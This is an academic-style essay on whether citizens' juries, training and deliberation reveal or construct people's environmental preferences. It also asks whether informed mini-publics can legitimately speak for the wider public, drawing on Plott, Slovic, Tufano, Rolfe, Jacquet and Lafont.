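A citizens' jury falls far short of an ideal adviser, since a few days of evidence don't make its members cleverer or kinder. It comes closer to Norlin's lower standard, under which people know as much as they are capable of knowing. How much we can learn from its verdict about an idealised preference depends on what the jurors disagreed about at the start. If they were wrong about whether a levee would hold, a few hours with an engineer may give them nearly everything an ideal adviser would have. But when they must decide how much wild places matter, their three days may be only one of many possible ways to reach an answer, and another might have led them to a different one.

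Suppose that before any jury meets, an official thinks it equally likely that fully informed residents would support or oppose a project. Juries back it 70% of the time when informed residents would support it, and 40% of the time when they wouldn't. After one favourable verdict, the chance that informed residents would support it is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) = about 64%.

After three favourable verdicts from independent juries, the probability is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064), or about 84%. If all three juries heard the same witnesses in the same order, the second and third verdicts would add much less evidence. An organiser could learn more by varying the witnesses and their order. If the verdict stayed the same, it would be better evidence of what people would want however they were informed.

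To check the objection about changed selves, researchers could also give the jury's reasons for its verdict to people who didn't attend. Most people could quickly understand the Borders jurors' worry about visitors, for example. If outsiders readily agreed, the verdict would be a short-distance extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense. If the jurors could only say that people had to attend to understand, they might have learned something hard to put into words, or they might have come to care about different things.

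Organisers could also borrow Railton's idea and ask jurors what they would advise a neighbour who knows as little as they once did. A juror who had come to love wetlands might offer £40 of her own money and still not advise the neighbour to pay that much. Ordinary juries and polls rarely separate what people would pay from what they would advise. Even with such checks, a verdict can be evidence of an idealised preference only if such a preference exists. If Infante and colleagues are right about the case at hand, the jurors formed their preference during the event, and any reason to follow it has to come from the fairness of the procedure.

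## Does training reveal preferences or create them?

Suppose a woman who has never thought much about marshes says she would pay $20 to restore one. After practising on similar questions and spending a morning with an ecologist, she says $45. She may have been willing to pay $45 all along and answered badly the first time, or she may have had no figure in mind until the practice and the ecologist helped to produce one. If she was correcting a bad answer, an official should use the $45. If she was forming a preference, a different morning might have led her to say $15, so the official needs some other reason to use the $45.

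Analysts take a side on this whenever they pick one of the two figures. *Valuing the cultural services of a forest protected area in Southwestern China* (2025), for example, bases its total value for a nature reserve on the average value people gave after deliberating online.

### Discovery and construction

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has consistent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar situation. On this view, people learn what they want "through a process of reflection and practice", and with enough experience and incentive their choices settle on preferences they already had. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, apply this to contingent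 valuation. If Plott is right, the inconsistent answers that trouble critics such as Hausman are errors in what people state and don't contradict the economic theory behind the surveys. Practice could remove these errors by teaching people how the procedure works ("institutional learning") or what their own tastes are ("value learning").

In simple form, this view says that

stated value = underlying value + effect of the procedure + random error.

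If the woman's underlying value is $45, an awkward question might lower her answer by $20 and a careless slip by another $5, so she says $20. Training shrinks both distortions but doesn't change the underlying value. On the rival view, she has no fixed underlying value, and the amount she is willing to pay depends partly on what people have asked and told her, and in what order.

The psychologist Paul Slovic defends the rival view in *The Construction of Preference*, arguing that people often form preferences while answering, especially when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that people care strongly about the environment but deny that they already have a dollar value for it. People can price groceries easily because they buy them every week. They have less practice pricing cars and homes,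 and none pricing clean air or endangered species. Gregory and colleagues therefore wanted survey designers to work like architects rather than archaeologists, a comparison Payne and colleagues later used. Kenter, Reed and Fazey, in *The Deliberative Value Formation model*, also start from the view that people have no ready-made values for complex goods such as ecosystems.

Many researchers hold a position in between. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff for the idea that newcomers construct their preferences while experienced people mostly have stable ones. For example, a man buying his first baby stroller can't tell whether a heavy one will be reassuringly steady or a nuisance to push, while a mother who has owned a heavy one knows she wants a light one. But both sides in the dispute expect her preference to be stable by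 now, so its stability doesn't show whether experience revealed it or created it.

Hoeffler and Ariely also point out that experience can either help someone weigh a product's features more consistently or change the weights she considers ideal. Many people dislike bitter beer at first and come to prefer it. It would be odd to say that they had liked it all along and were mistaken about their first sip.

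The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised a deeper objection to Plott's hypothesis, which the economist Robert Sugden describes in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). Kahneman said Plott assumes people are rational underneath and uses psychology only to explain their mistakes. He compared this to studying eyesight by explaining only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly in clear weather. A theory of vision has to explain both. By the same reasoning, a theory of preferences has to explain how trained respondents arrive at consistent answers, rather than assume they had those answers from the start.

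### Practice

Some of the best evidence for construction comes from gamblers. On the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets:

- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet wins 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but set a higher selling price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who chose the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it can be expensive. If a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 15, a dealer can sell her the long shot for 15, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 10, leaving her with no bet and 5 fewer chips.

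In 1979 Plott and David Grether ran experiments intended to discredit these findings. They offered better incentives and controlled for a long list of possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This partly supports Plott, because it shows people can learn to be consistent. But the woman in the example could become consistent either by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet. The penalties would stop either way, so we can't infer from her later consistency which bet she preferred before.

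Slovic attributes many reversals to the form of the question. People who answer in dollars pay more attention to the dollar amounts on offer. When the prizes were things like film passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same effect could distort environmental surveys. Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a computer upgrade, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. A referendum and a willingness-to-pay survey could therefore rank the two differently, even with the same well-informed respondents. Practice at either procedure might make people more consistent without making the two rankings agree.

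Hoeffler and Ariely tested how practice affects people's choices. In one experiment, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all six ovens in the study. A choice counted as inconsistent if the student later rated another oven in the set more highly. The share of inconsistent choices fell from 60% in the first half of the session to 49% in the second. Someone choosing at random would be inconsistent about two-thirds of the time, so the students at first did only slightly better than chance. With practice, they also chose faster and grew more certain about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them.

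Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that repeated choices stabilise preferences. We can't tell from their measure whether the preferences already existed, though, because it is based on how well choices match the final ratings. If a student's tastes drifted during the session, her later choices would match those ratings better just because she made them at nearly the same time.

Their experiment with unpleasant noises shows that confidence is a poor sign of a settled preference. They paid 84 students to listen to noises that varied in loudness, length and pay. In the first 20 rounds, one group only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. Two other groups chose between noises. One had easy choices, in which one noise paid more and was otherwise identical, while the other had to put up with something worse to earn more. Everyone then made 45 hard choices of this second kind and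 divided 100 points among the ten noises.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often their choices contradicted their final scores. Contradictions became rarer over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. This fits Hoeffler and Ariely's view that facing trade-offs settles preferences fastest. But students who had started with easy choices felt much surer of their later answers than those who had started with hard ones. Easy practice questions could therefore make survey respondents more confident without making their answers more reliable.

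### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Practice may also make answers consistent with one another without giving them a sound starting point. Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) argued that people's valuations can be consistent even when they start from an arbitrary number. An older experiment, described by Gregory and colleagues, illustrates this. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a loss to society various kinds of death were. One group compared each death with a financial loss of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000.

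On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the financial loss, and the second group judged it 0.89 times as serious, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so they agreed closely about which deaths were worse. But the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100. More practice might have made the comparisons even more consistent, but it wouldn't have shown which set of dollar values to use. Gregory and colleagues think people had no monetary value for these deaths in mind, though they allow that there may be other explanations.

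Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested more directly whether repeated markets reveal preferences or create them. He put 200 students into 32 separate markets of five or seven people and offered to pay them to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. All had already tasted the mixture. The students said which payments, from 1p to £3, they would accept. The middle figure in each market became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price. Each market repeated this six times.

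Nobody could buy the drink elsewhere or sell it on, and one student's disgust was no guide to another's, so the price gave students no good reason to change their minds. If practice helps people discover their preferences, the averages in different markets should stay about the same, because Tufano assigned students at random. If the price shapes their preferences, each market should drift towards its own price. Tufano's simplest version of this is

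new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is how far people move towards the last price.

Suppose two markets each have five students, whose first bids average £1. In market A, the bids are 40p, 60p, 80p, £1.20 and £2, so the price is 80p. In market B, they are 30p, 60p, £1.20, £1.40 and £1.50, so the price is £1.20. If everyone moves halfway towards the price after each round, the averages change as follows:

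| Round | Average bid in market A | Average bid in market B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 | 90p | £1.10 |
| 3 | 85p | £1.15 |
| 6 | about 81p | about £1.19 |

An observer who saw only market A would conclude that practice had revealed a true value of about 80p.

The real markets diverged in a similar way. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, close to the 16% or so that chance alone would produce with this many groups. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%. Bids within each market had converged on a figure that depended on who else was in that market, so the convergence alone doesn't show that people were correcting their errors.

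Not every arbitrary number has this effect. Before the first round, Tufano had shown students a price of 5p, 25p or £1.25, following a method used by Ariely and colleagues, and it made no significant difference. He suspects this was because his students answered yes or no to a series of prices, while Ariely and colleagues had asked people to name a figure. This somewhat supports Arrow and colleagues' advice to ask about a fixed price, although yes-or-no questions didn't stop students from moving towards the market price later.

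The wider evidence on market experience is mixed. Tufano notes that a similar study by Braga and colleagues found no significant drift towards the price, and that in several other studies, including one by John List (2003), people with repeated market experience behaved as standard theory predicts. But Sugden and his colleagues found that inconsistencies often survived repeated practice for real money. Any greater consistency among experienced traders could also reflect selection rather than learning, because consistent people may be more likely to become traders and stay in business.

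### New facts

Learning a fact can change a person's answer without revealing or creating a basic preference, as happened with the resident who learned a restoration project's true odds. Gibson and Burton base their distinction between beliefs and preferences on a theory by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, in which people's preferences for basic things such as health stay stable and only their views about how to get them change.

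Besides the two studies of American wetlands, Gibson and Burton's review includes the following:

| What people valued | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heathland in Dorset, England | Facts about the site, about the threatened habitat, both or neither | No effect on willingness to pay |
| Humpback whales | A film about the whales or about making a television commercial | No significant difference |
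| A trout fishery in Wisconsin | Extra facts about stocking and catches, with or without the programme's cost | Same average, but a different spread of answers |
| Remote mountain lakes | Basic facts, scientific facts, or views on the lakes' importance for research | Higher willingness to pay with more complex information, though not uniformly |
| Forests in Saskatchewan, Canada | Workshops and contact with researchers, or no preparation | No significant difference in preferences |

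The studies that found no effect don't show that people had settled preferences. Participants may have known the facts already or ignored them, or some may have raised their offers while others lowered theirs. The facts may also have had no bearing on what participants cared about. To tell whether training reveals preferences or creates them, researchers need to compare people who reach the same level of knowledge by different routes.

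An experiment by Karl Samples and colleagues shows how much the choice of facts can matter. They asked people to divide a sum of money among a rabbit, a monkey and a rat. Before the animals were described, people gave them similar amounts. When people learned what the animals looked like, they gave more to the monkey. When they learned instead how endangered the animals were, they gave $21.60 to the rat, the only one that was both endangered and possible to save, $4.86 to the monkey and $3.37 to the rabbit. Gibson and Burton reasonably argue that people needed some information to make a sensible choice. But both kinds of information were accurate, and an organiser who gave only one kind would have influenced which animal got the money.

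Some facts change people's answers without helping them predict what a policy will achieve. In a study of woodland in the Trossachs, in Scotland, Nick Hanley and colleagues showed some people maps of past woodland cover. People who saw a map were more likely to support a change in woodland cover, and those who saw the map from the 1750s were less likely to choose a reduction. The old map didn't help them predict how much they would enjoy a wood planted next year. It may have changed what landscape they considered normal, which looks more like forming a preference than correcting a forecast. But someone who cares about restoring the historical landscape would have learned something relevant from it.

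The way researchers present the facts can matter too. Ian Bateman and colleagues gave some people tables of figures about land use and showed others the same options in virtual reality. People who saw the virtual landscape were less prone to treat losses as much worse than gains, and their choices contained less random error. Plott would expect this result, since people seem to have understood the same facts better. But a vivid picture can also provoke feelings that a table doesn't, so the reduction in random error is better evidence for discovery than a change in the average would be.

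### Group discussion

Discussion usually follows a briefing, so researchers have to measure opinions at several points to separate the effects of the two. *Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation* reports how people around the Inner Forth, a stretch of estuary in Scotland, valued changes to their shoreline. Their preferences diverged after they learned about the issues, then converged on the two most important features after discussion. By the end they were willing to pay substantially less, and the statistical model fitted their choices slightly better.

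If information only removed random error, people's preferences should look more alike after learning, not less. The divergence could still reflect preferences people already had, because a vague question can hide real differences. Two residents who both say they want a "healthier shoreline" may find out that one cares about birds and the other about flooding. The agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, because people may have heard good reasons to change their minds or may have wanted to get along.

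Macmillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006) tried to separate the effects of information and discussion in two studies that Gibson and Burton review. In one, people said what they would pay to bring back the red kite, a bird of prey. Some received basic information, others received more detail, and a third group received the detail and then discussed it. The average offer changed significantly from start to end, but the extra detail made no significant difference, so time to think may have mattered more than the additional facts.

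The other study was about wind power, which was more familiar. Neither the amount of information nor discussion significantly changed the average offer. When the researchers presented a negative report, people with only basic information lowered their offers, while those who knew more did not. Detailed information apparently protected people from being swayed by one report, but more of the better-informed became unsure of what they wanted.

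Geleta, Janmaat and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing Environmental Public Goods*, describe citizens' juries as a method of "non-rational persuasion". Their participants answered a survey about conservation, and some then volunteered for a paid jury. Geleta (2017) gives more detail in *Measuring citizens' preferences for protecting environmental resources*. The survey asked about protecting groundwater, salmon habitat and sensitive ecosystems and keeping the area rural, all funded by a property levy on residents. The jurors met for two 90-minute sessions over two days. The researchers compared them with people of similar social and economic background who had taken the survey twice but hadn't volunteered.

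After deliberating, the jurors differed less from one another than members of the comparison group did. Geleta and colleagues also found that the jurors divided a budget in a way that was inconsistent with the preferences of the whole survey sample. But in the dissertation Geleta concludes that deliberation "improves" how people value the environment, which is hard to reconcile with calling it non-rational.

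Disagreement might have fallen because the jurors all understood the problem better after learning how much water the salmon needed, but one forceful juror who kept bringing up the salmon might have reduced it just as much. To show that persuasion was non-rational, researchers would need evidence that people moved towards the group without learning anything or hearing a better argument. Matching people on background also doesn't rule out a difference in temperament.

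### Four tests of an improvement

Training can make people more consistent, more confident or more alike without making their answers better. Even so, an organiser could look for four signs that a change is an improvement:

1. People who start with opposite views converge, and they do so for the same reasons.
2. The new answer lasts.
3. People reach it whatever order the information comes in.
4. They still endorse it once they learn how the change came about.

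Opposite starting points matter because agreement within a single group is easy to produce. Each of Tufano's markets moved towards agreement on a price, but the price differed between markets. A better test would put supporters and opponents of a marsh project in separate groups, so that neither could pressure the other, and have both hear the same witnesses. If most people in both groups opposed the project afterwards because an engineer had convinced them that the levee would fail, that would be strong evidence that they had corrected a mistake. If the supporters turned against it because of the cost and the opponents remained against it because they disliked the developer, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

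The Inner Forth study and Geleta's jury both found more agreement after discussion, but neither ran this test. Tufano's experiment came closest because he compared separate groups, and those groups moved apart. Reasons are essential to the test because convergence can have other causes, such as the built-in tendencies of the language models in Jang and colleagues' simulated discussions.

Organisers of Deliberative Polls have checked whether changes in opinion last, and after America in One Room the move towards the centre persisted for at least a year. The experiments on practice provide much less evidence about this because they were short. Tufano's sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and students in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments rated the options immediately after choosing among them. A follow-up survey should also ask what people remember. If someone returns to her old opinion because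 she has forgotten the engineer's evidence, the new opinion may still have been the better one. If she remembers the evidence and goes back anyway, the change was probably a product of the event. Persistence alone doesn't show that the new opinion is better, because people can hold on to a mistake for years.

As the example of the film and the farm visit showed, two people can learn the same true things and end up on opposite sides. Researchers can easily test whether order matters by giving the same material to different people in different sequences. Kahneman described an informal version of this test to Sugden. People imagined losing a theatre ticket and losing the same value in cash, in one order or the other, and said each time whether they would buy a ticket. Those who first imagined losing the ticket often said no, then changed to yes when they imagined losing cash. Those who started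 with the cash said yes and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. If people only wanted to appear consistent, they should have kept their first answer in both orders. Kahneman took the difference as a sign that they trusted their answer about cash more.

There is little formal evidence on whether the order of information affects environmental valuations. John Hoehn and Alan Randall gave people eight pieces of information about damage to the Coeur d'Alene River basin in the United States, and asked how serious the damage seemed after each one. Gibson and Burton report that the effect of new information depended on what people already knew, which makes it plausible that order would matter. But the researchers put everyone in one group and asked for willingness to pay only at the end. Giving the eight facts in random order would have tested whether order mattered. Hoeffler and Ariely's results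 also suggest that early experience can have a lasting effect on confidence, since students who began with easy choices stayed more confident throughout 45 hard ones.

Asking people whether they endorse a preference once they know what influenced it comes closest to finding out whether they regard it as their own. Tufano could have told students in a market with a price of 60p that a similar group had settled on £1.50, and asked whether they still thought 60p was enough for drinking the mixture. Many might have asked for more. By contrast, the resident who learned the true odds of a restoration project would probably be happy to hear that those odds had changed her vote.

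Kahneman believed that people can often say which answer is more truly theirs, such as the one they give when calm or after time to reflect. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), he and Amos Tversky had gone further and claimed that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for this, and he thinks Kahneman later withdrew the claim. Kahneman also described a case in which asking people which answer they endorse doesn't settle the matter. Many people prefer one public health programme when its results are described as lives saved, and another when the same results are described as lives lost. When he and Tversky informally showed people that they had done this, the people were "dumbfounded" and couldn't say which choice was right.

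Sugden doubts that endorsement settles as much as Kahneman hoped, because the setting may influence it too. A juror may approve of her new concern for marshes while she is with the other jurors, then think it was a passing enthusiasm when she gets home. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking her in both places. If her answers differ, they still have to ask whether each setting revealed her endorsement or created it.

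### When a change fails the tests

Officials may still have to decide about the marsh even when people's answers depend on the order of the witnesses. If preferences are constructed, officials can at least insist on a good procedure. Gregory and colleagues suggest finding out what matters to people about the environment before writing the survey, and helping them weigh those things one at a time instead of asking for a single overall figure. They also want surveys to leave out legally irrelevant considerations. People may offer more to repair a habitat if a company they detest damaged it, but under the American rules on damages, the polluter's identity shouldn't affect what the habitat is worth.

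Such rules can make a valuation easier to defend, but they also influence the result. A resident may think the decision should be about blame, and a designer who leaves blame out has overruled her. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Doctors are supposed to give patients the facts and let them choose. But if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, she influences the choice even if she tries to stand back. MacLean thinks she should help patients form their preferences deliberately, through a longer conversation, without dominating them. He offers no simple rule for telling when she has gone too far.

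## Can the informed speak for everyone else?

Suppose the woman who raised her offer for the marsh from $20 to $45 passes all four tests, so an official has good reason to think $45 is her better answer. Her neighbours haven't practised on similar questions or spent a morning with an ecologist, and many of them would still say $20. If the official multiplies $45 by the number of households in the region, he is treating every household as if it had had her preparation.

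### When a briefing spoils the sample

Rolfe (1996) raised this problem at a conference of Australian agricultural economists in *Why the Costs of Performance Matter for Contingent Valuation Studies*. To ask people how much they value an endangered species, interviewers have to explain what it is and how it could be protected, often with photographs or maps. Respondents learn more by working through the choice. They may also conclude that the species must be important because researchers are asking about it. Rolfe argues that by the time they answer, they are no longer an unbiased sample of the population, even if they were chosen at random. Their answers apply to other people only if those people come to know as much.

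Suppose a region has 500,000 households and a marsh would cost $6 million to restore. Households in a random sample say they would pay $5 each before a briefing and $20 each afterwards. Across the region, that comes to $2.5 million before the briefing and $10 million after it, so the restoration is worth its cost only by the second figure. A larger sample wouldn't settle which figure to use, because the gap between them isn't due to sampling error. An official would use the $5 figure to forecast a vote, and perhaps the $20 figure to design a policy.

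Rolfe's second worry applies even to an official who wants the informed figure. He pictures each person as having a queue of environmental goods they might pay for. A survey about one frog moves it to the front of the respondents' queues, and a survey of other people does the same for a beetle. If analysts extend both results to the whole population, they assume that both animals are at the front of everyone's queue. Rolfe calls this error multiple counting.

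Suppose a household would pay at most $100 a year to protect wildlife of every kind. Researchers run twenty surveys about twenty species, each with a new sample, and the average offer is always $15. Adding the results implies the household would pay $300. Rolfe notes that biologists believe hundreds of thousands of species are in danger. At $15 each, saving 100,000 of them would be worth $1.5 million a year to every household.

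Hausman treated similar results as a sign that people invent their answers. Rolfe suggests, more charitably, that each respondent may have answered sensibly about the one species an interviewer had just brought to their attention. Reminding people about other species and their own budgets, as Arrow and colleagues recommended, should reduce the error. But Rolfe observes that these reminders tend to be short and general, while the description of the species is long and vivid.

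He suggests using the cost of a survey as a rough check. If informing and interviewing each respondent is expensive, informing the whole population equally well could be expensive too. In his example, informing everyone might cost $50 a person, which is more than the typical informed person would pay to protect the species. The survey's cost is only an upper limit on the cost of informing the public, because news coverage and schools can do it more cheaply. If the media have already covered an issue heavily, respondents may know little more than anyone else, and the problem can disappear.

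The check makes more sense for some benefits than for others. A levee protects a family that has never heard of it, so the value the family would place on the levee if informed could be a fair measure of what they gain, even if nobody informs them. It is less clear what the family gains from the survival of a beetle they will never hear of. Rolfe thinks a small group of "super informed" people, like a jury, could still value such unknown species, as long as analysts say that the value depends on the public learning about them.

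He also recommends choice modelling, in which respondents choose repeatedly between scenarios that differ in several ways. Respondents can't tell which good the researcher is interested in, so no single good gets undue priority. Citizens' juries are particularly prone to giving one good undue priority, since jurors may spend four days considering a single marsh. An organiser could ask them to divide a fixed budget between the marsh, a clinic and a bus service, with equal time for each, although the jury would then learn less about the marsh.

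### Who accepts the invitation

Random selection produces a random group only if the people selected agree to come. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected acceptance rates from earlier research and from three events in Belgium:

| Event | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks | about 1% |
| Three Belgian mini-publics | about 3% |
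| Ontario's assembly on electoral reform | 5.7% |
| The Dutch assembly on electoral reform | 6.2% |
| British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform | 7.4% |
| British citizens' juries | usually about 20% |
| Deliberative Polls | about 20% |
| Eleven local juries in Spain | 29.7% on average |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 30% |

Jacquet warns that organisers calculate these rates in very different ways, so the ranking may not mean much. Even in the best cases, about 70% of the people invited said no. At one of the Belgian events, in Grez-Doiceau, volunteers telephoned 115 randomly selected numbers but recruited only three participants that way. The other 44 came through friends, family or advertisements.

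The people who accept are on average older and better educated than the population, and more of them are men. They are also more interested in politics and more confident that they can influence it. Jacquet adds that these differences are much smaller than in more traditional political activities, so a mini-public may still look more like the population than a party meeting does. The imbalance can be obvious when organisers make no effort to correct it. Lisbon's citizens' assembly reserved no seats for particular groups. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members, like elected officials, were more likely than other residents to have white-collar jobs and more formal education.

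To find out why people refuse, Jacquet interviewed some who had turned down the three Belgian invitations. He identified six kinds of reason:

- they concentrated on their family and private life;
- they didn't feel competent to discuss politics;
- they avoided speaking or attending in public;
- they had something else to do on the day;
- they felt alienated from politics altogether;
- they expected the event to have no effect.

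People who decline because of a clash of dates probably do little to bias the sample. Those who decline for the other reasons could bias it more, because their opinions may differ from those of people who attend. For example, people who expect politicians to ignore them might be more sceptical of a promise to maintain a marsh. The three Belgian events covered expenses but paid no fee, so McFadden's remedy of paying people to serve might have brought in some who refused. Payment seems less likely to persuade someone who dreads speaking in front of strangers.

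Organisers usually try to correct the imbalance with a second draw. University of Zurich's *Sortition* reports that about 22,000 people received an invitation to the Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025 and 2,004 registered, or roughly 9%. The organisers then drew 100 members from these volunteers. According to University of Zurich's *Composition*, men, highly educated people and frequent voters were over-represented among the volunteers. The second draw largely corrected this, though the assembly still had slightly too few people who rarely vote or who had left education after compulsory schooling. The draw also took account of political orientation, which many assemblies leave out.

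Quotas of this kind can hide a gap. Suppose half a population is female and half is under 45, and the organisers of a 40-member panel require 20 women and 20 people under 45. A panel of 20 older women and 20 younger men meets both quotas without including a single younger woman. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, designed a selection method that deals with such combinations. They estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, then give a better chance of selection to volunteers whose acceptance was less likely. In simple form,

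chance of selection from the pool ∝ 1 / (chance of accepting the invitation).

Suppose organisers invite 5,000 graduates and 5,000 non-graduates, and 8% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates accept. The pool then contains 400 graduates and 100 non-graduates. For a panel of 50, the method gives each graduate in the pool a 6.25% chance of selection and each non-graduate a 25% chance, so it selects about 25 from each group. Everyone invited had the same 0.5% overall chance of reaching the panel (0.08 × 6.25% for graduates and 0.02 × 25% for non-graduates).

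This makes the draw fairer, but it can't make people who volunteer think like people who don't. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, so it can't represent people who would never say yes. Suppose 5% of the population would accept, and 65% of them support a project after deliberating, but only 45% of the other 95% would have supported it if they had attended. Support in a fully informed population would then be 0.05 × 65% + 0.95 × 45% = 46%, so the project would lack majority support despite its clear majority in the assembly.

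Nobody can observe the 45%, because it belongs to people who stayed at home. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher et al., 2025) says that causal evidence on citizens' assemblies is still limited and that most studies' designs can't deal adequately with selection bias.

### Lafont's objection

Even a perfect sample might lack the right to decide for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts for the sake of argument that a mini-public can mirror the population, but still opposes giving it the final decision. Her argument in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) starts from the idea that citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose. On this view, even a good law is legitimate only if the people who have to obey it can endorse it as their own.

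Supporters of powerful mini-publics usually claim that deliberation filters out ignorance and manipulation, and that random selection makes the group mirror the people. Lafont argues that using either claim to justify handing the group a decision undermines the other.

If we should obey a mini-public because it makes better decisions, it is hard to see why its members should resemble the public. A panel with some foreign experts might do better still. So might a panel that excluded anyone with a bias on the issue, as courts do when they choose jurors. The argument also goes too far, because if uninformed opinion deserves no hearing, the state should let mini-publics replace elections as well. Lafont sees obeying a mini-public for this reason as a more egalitarian form of deference to experts.

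The members were like everyone else when they arrived, but once the briefing has changed their minds, they differ from the public on the issue they are deciding. That is a problem if they are supposed to speak for the public because they resemble it. This is a political version of Rolfe's statistical complaint. A citizen who opposed a project at the start, as most members did, can't tell whether she would have joined those who changed their minds or those who didn't.

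Lafont calls what such a system asks of her blind deference. In a later reply to critics, Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, separates three things the phrase could mean:

- *Informationally blind*: the person knows nothing about the issue.
- *Reflectively blind*: she has no reason at all for choosing whom to defer to.
- *Politically blind*: she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself if she thought it through with the relevant information.

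Lafont objects only to political blindness. Someone who knows nothing about sewage treatment can reasonably leave it to a representative who shares her aims. But if she picks the representative by tossing a coin, she has no idea whether his decisions will fit her values. Lafont thinks people who must accept a random sample's decisions are in the same position.

In Lafont's example, a mother forbids her son to text while driving and is sure that his arguments are wrong. Lafont thinks the mother still owes him an answer, because otherwise he can only obey and can't come to agree. Estlund makes a similar point about experts with "who made you boss?", but Lafont extends it to ordinary people chosen by lot.

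### The replies

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggests that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorised a body and can later withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that citizens could authorise a dictator on the same terms, and this wouldn't make the country a democracy. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proved in 1969 that, under certain conditions, majority rule is the voting rule under which a person gets her way most often. Robert Goodin uses this result to raise a harder case, asking whether someone who defers to the majority for that reason does so blindly. Lafont agrees that such a person doesn't, because they have a reason to expect decisions they would endorse.

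This concession seems to give citizens a reason to defer to mini-publics. If a representative panel ends up 70% in favour of a project, a citizen who knows nothing unusual about herself has some reason to think she would have ended up in favour too. But most citizens do know something about themselves. Suppose a panel has 60 people from towns and 40 from farms, and after deliberating, 80% of the townspeople and 25% of the farmers support restoring a marsh. The project wins with 48 + 10 = 58 votes. A farmer who hears only the total would wrongly expect to agree with it. If the organisers publish the figures for each group, she no longer has to defer blindly, but she also learns that people like her mostly stayed opposed, which is a reason not to defer.

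Fishkin, whose Deliberative Polls are Lafont's main example, replies that people who didn't take part can be told why participants changed their minds. In 2011 he helped run a poll on whether Japan should replace its state pension with individual investment accounts. Support fell from 69% to 29%, mainly because participants didn't want to bear the investment risk. Anyone can understand that reason without having attended. Fishkin's reply works less well when people change their minds because of an experience that outsiders can't easily share, such as meeting a farmer who would lose his land.

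He also argues that a government has to respond to some measure of public opinion, and that an ordinary poll leaves out nearly everyone too. He compares the choice to one between a jury's votes before and after the trial, where nobody would use the first vote. The comparison is persuasive against governments that follow opinion polls, but less so against a referendum, which doesn't leave anyone out.

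Fishkin's most ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to attend local versions of a Deliberative Poll, with about 500 people at each. He now thinks online groups with automated moderators could greatly reduce the cost. Nobody would have to defer to a sample if nearly everyone attended, but if only some did, self-selection would return on a much larger scale.

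Lafont would keep mini-publics, and looks for ways they could help citizens make up their own minds. The obvious compromise is to let an assembly propose and the electorate decide, though Lafont notes that voters who have never heard the assembly's reasons will vote based on the uninformed opinions it was supposed to improve.

### When electorates had the last word

Voters in Canada and Ireland have voted on several proposals that citizens' assemblies had considered. Irish ballot papers ask only whether the voter approves a bill to amend the constitution, so the table gives the key words of each Irish amendment instead.

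| Vote | What the assembly recommended | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, May 2005 | The single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats | Whether to change to this system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform" | 57.7% yes, but the law required 60% |
| Ontario, October 2007 | A mixed system, with local members and extra seats to make the result proportional | Which system Ontario should use, the existing one or the assembly's | About 37% for the assembly's |
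| Ireland, May 2015 | Allowing same-sex marriage | Two people may marry "without distinction as to their sex" | 62.1% yes |
| Ireland, May 2018 | Replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion with a power for parliament to legislate | "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy" | 66.4% yes |
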